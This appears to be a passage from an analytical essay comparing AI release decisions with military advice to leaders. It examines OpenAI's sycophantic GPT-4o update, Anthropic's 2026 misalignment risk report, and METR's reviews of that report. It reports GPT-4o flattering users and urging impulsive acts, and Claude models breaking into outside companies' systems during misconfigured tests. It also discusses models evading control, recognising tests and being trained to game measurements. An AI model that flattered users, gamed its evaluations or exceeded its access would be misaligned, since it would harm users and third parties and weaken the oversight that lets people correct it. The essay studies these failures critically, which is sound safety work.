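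The comparison is weaker if the executive wants to release a model and the safety staff want to wait. Safety staff could exaggerate a danger, as critics accused officers of doing over Bosnia and Syria, but staff who depend on an eager executive for their jobs may be more tempted to play it down. General Caine's reported caution around Trump is a closer parallel than Powell's open resistance. For this executive, advisers who can safely disagree matter more than a longer list of options. Anthropic promises that people who report violations will be protected from retaliation, and that non-disparagement agreements will not stop employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI appoints members of its advisory group for one year, which could make them less candid if they want another term.

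Executives and the staff who prepare release decisions may also share a commercial interest in release. Crawford and Sobel's model suggests that a chief executive may then get excellent information from those staff. But most of the people who bear the risk are outside the company. For them, the president's closest counterpart is a public official, and the whole company resembles a Pentagon that has agreed on its position before meeting the president. Unlike a president, the official usually cannot order the company to prepare another option.

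The largest difference from military planning is that outsiders can repeat many of the tests. Nobody could rerun the Iraq surge with two brigades instead of five, but anyone with access to a released model can try to get past its safeguards. Before release, though, outsiders depend on what the developer lets them see. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built an internal version of the test with 20 newer flaws. That version was more informative, but outsiders could not simply repeat it.

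OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began assessments inside the company in November 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. These assessors could be the second adviser that theorists recommend, but only if they see enough to contradict OpenAI's staff and can tell someone outside the company what they found.

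Even when a test is repeated with the same result, the executive still has to judge whether that result is acceptable. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks in OpenAI's tests, up from 59% for its predecessor. An outsider who got the same result might still think that complying with about one request in twelve was too often, or might trust the other safeguards to prevent harm in those cases.

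## The GPT-4o update of 2025 and Anthropic's risk report of 2026

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users, and four days later it began rolling the update back. The new version's responses flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had tested the update before the launch and later published the results and explained how it had weighed them, so outsiders can follow this decision more closely than most release decisions.

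### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not mention that anyone had doubted the update. In *2nd May 2025*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalled criticising the first explanation as "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller second one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025).

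OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

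OpenAI also tested the combined model before the launch:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update | They seemed to like it | Measured approval and usage |
| Hands-on use by experienced staff | Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off | No numbers, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy |
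| A test for sycophancy | None | Researchers were studying related problems, but not as part of the release process |

The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users and did not measure whether the model was too agreeable to ordinary users.

The users' verdict was also less independent than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks and then judged it partly by them. A model that had learned to please people would do well on this test whether or not it had become more useful. McChrystal's planners had a similar problem in 2009, when both of their methods for estimating how many troops they needed assumed the same strategy.

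### Launch or withhold

OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI knew about the testers' doubts, so staff had not kept the bad news to themselves. But the testers had only an impression to set against the numbers that favored launching. OpenAI seems to have mistaken precision for better evidence, much as a president might trust Pentagon officials over diplomats because the officials sounded surer. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout, so it is unclear who made the decision and whether that person spoke to the testers or read a summary.

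OpenAI's account mentions no option between launching and withholding. The company could have delayed the update long enough to write a test for sycophancy, removed the new score, or offered the update to volunteers first. Staff may have discussed some of these options without leaving a public record.

A delay would probably have done little harm, because users would have kept the version of GPT-4o they already had, which OpenAI later restored. So the usual pressure to avoid a bad default outcome does not explain the launch. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI did not think the decision was important. It expected "a fairly subtle update" and did not announce it in advance, although 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

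By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This was easier than recalling an invasion, and a company that can reverse a release has a better excuse for trying one. But OpenAI could not take back the advice people had already received.

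Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- let volunteers try some updates first, in an "alpha" phase.

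The alpha phase adds a real option between withholding an update and releasing it to everyone. The promise to act on impressions is harder to apply, because OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly. An executive facing the same evidence again would be allowed to stop the launch but would still have to decide whether a vague unease justified stopping it.

### Anthropic's argument for low risk

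OpenAI used the GPT-4o tests to judge whether an update was good enough to launch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, addressed the harder question of whether the company's models, as they stood on 15 July, might cause a catastrophe. One section dealt with misalignment, which roughly means a model doing something that a well-informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic gave it. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

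The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. Anthropic divided the risk into three sources: misalignment it knew about, unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each source,

risk = chance that it exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

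Anthropic then argued that each source contributed little. It said that known misalignment was doing little serious harm and that widespread unknown misalignment was "very unlikely", partly because training and testing should have revealed it. It was less confident about unknown misalignment that depends on the situation. Anthropic expected its safeguards to stop most of the harm from known or situation-dependent misalignment, but thought they were only "somewhat likely" to stop harm from widespread misalignment it had missed.

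Anthropic also claimed that the models were unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, and acknowledged that several of its other claims would fail if this one was wrong. Together, the claims implied a "very low" risk, but Anthropic raised its rating to "low" to allow for uncertainty.

Mowshowitz thought the formula was true but hard to use, because nobody knows how to measure its terms. He objected more strongly to Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, such as escaping the company's control or undermining safety research. Anthropic argued that the list was sufficient. He replied that showing how one would handle eight chosen dangers is little evidence of how one would handle a danger nobody chose. The list also left out honest mistakes by a model, although he thought recent incidents at OpenAI had involved mostly incidental harm. A risk assessment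 can omit a danger in the same way that a military staff can leave a course of action off the list of options it gives a president.

He also gave Anthropic credit for disclosing alarming things it could have kept quiet. The company listed limitations of its own argument, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and included a review of the section by its own model, Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Claude's review raised the concern that a developer who knows what it will measure may train the model to do well on that measurement. OpenAI had done something similar with users' thumbs-up clicks.

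### Why METR agreed

Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, nevertheless reviewed the misalignment section for Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording and improved its methods but kept its conclusions.

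METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Even when a company correctly concludes that a risk is low, the reason it is low affects what the company can safely do next. The table applies Anthropic's formula to two imaginary models. Neither Anthropic nor METR gave these numbers.

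| | Well aligned and well guarded | Too weak to do much harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is seriously misaligned | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that it could then cause a catastrophe | 50% | 0.2% |
| Chance that safeguards would fail to stop it | 10% | 50% |
| Overall risk | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Overall risk if a successor's chance of being able to cause a catastrophe is 50% | 0.05% | 12.5% |

The two models carry the same risk today. An executive could build a stronger version of the first without adding to the risk, as long as the training and safeguards worked equally well on it. A stronger version of the second would be 250 times as dangerous. An executive who read only that the risk was low could not tell which model the company had. METR said Anthropic's models in July were more like the second, though surely much less extreme.

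METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods rate the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low. If they also rate it "low" 80% of the time when it is high, a "low" rating reduces the executive's estimate from 10% to only about 8.6%. If they miss a high risk just 10% of the time, the same rating reduces the estimate to about 1.2%. OpenAI's A/B test was also weak at detecting a problem, because users might have liked a sycophantic model as much as a helpful one.

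The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's leaders had the examples when they approved the report, but customers, officials and anyone else who had to rely on the published text did not.

An estimate can therefore serve an executive reasonably well and still mislead the public. Senators also received less information than the White House about Dempsey's options for Syria, but they could question him at a hearing. Readers of Anthropic's public report could not ask about an example they didn't know existed.

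### What other checks turned up

Earlier in the year, METR had similarly judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the judgment about what the model could do rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Staff who use a model every day know it better than almost anyone, but they also work for the company that wants to sell it, and 16 people is a small sample for a claim about catastrophic risk.

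In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

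Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it showed only which side of a threshold the estimate fell on, not how close it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had reworded its threshold for automated research since the previous report, so the company was writing both the estimate and the threshold the estimate had to stay under.

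METR had far more access for this work than for its October review, including interviews with researchers and scores for unreleased models. METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

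Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied publicly to the November assessment. According to Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs move faster. The risk of speeding up other labs is a serious concern for anyone worried about a race between AI companies, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered without seeing the redacted text.

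Some of the gaps were unknown to Anthropic's leaders when they read the February report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. In February, a chief executive could have read the whole report carefully and still misunderstood the safeguards.

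During security tests, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the real internet, and they broke into outside companies' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth in a set that the first search had missed (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

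Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no other incidents as serious as the first three. Mowshowitz had already cited those three against the August report, in which Anthropic argued that it would probably notice dangerous behaviour by its models. Anthropic had noticed them only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. This supports METR's doubts about the monitoring, though it doesn't show that Anthropic would miss a catastrophe, which might be more conspicuous.

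### Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic also restricted the release of its Claude Mythos models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, assessed how the model might cause harm and how Anthropic had monitored its training. Such an assessment can justify caution, but executives would also need to compare a restricted release with a longer delay or with a general release under tighter limits.

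Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed the delay of Mythos among safety measures that had cost the company commercially. If the delay did have a commercial cost, an earlier or wider release was a real option rather than a throwaway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the measures on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced the company to take them.

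In its August report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it was using internally and did not plan to release. SiliconANGLE put the unreleased model in its headline, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz could think of several good reasons not to release it: the model might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. Withholding it from customers did not remove the risk, because Anthropic's staff were using it, and much of the report's misalignment section concerned what a model might do inside the company.
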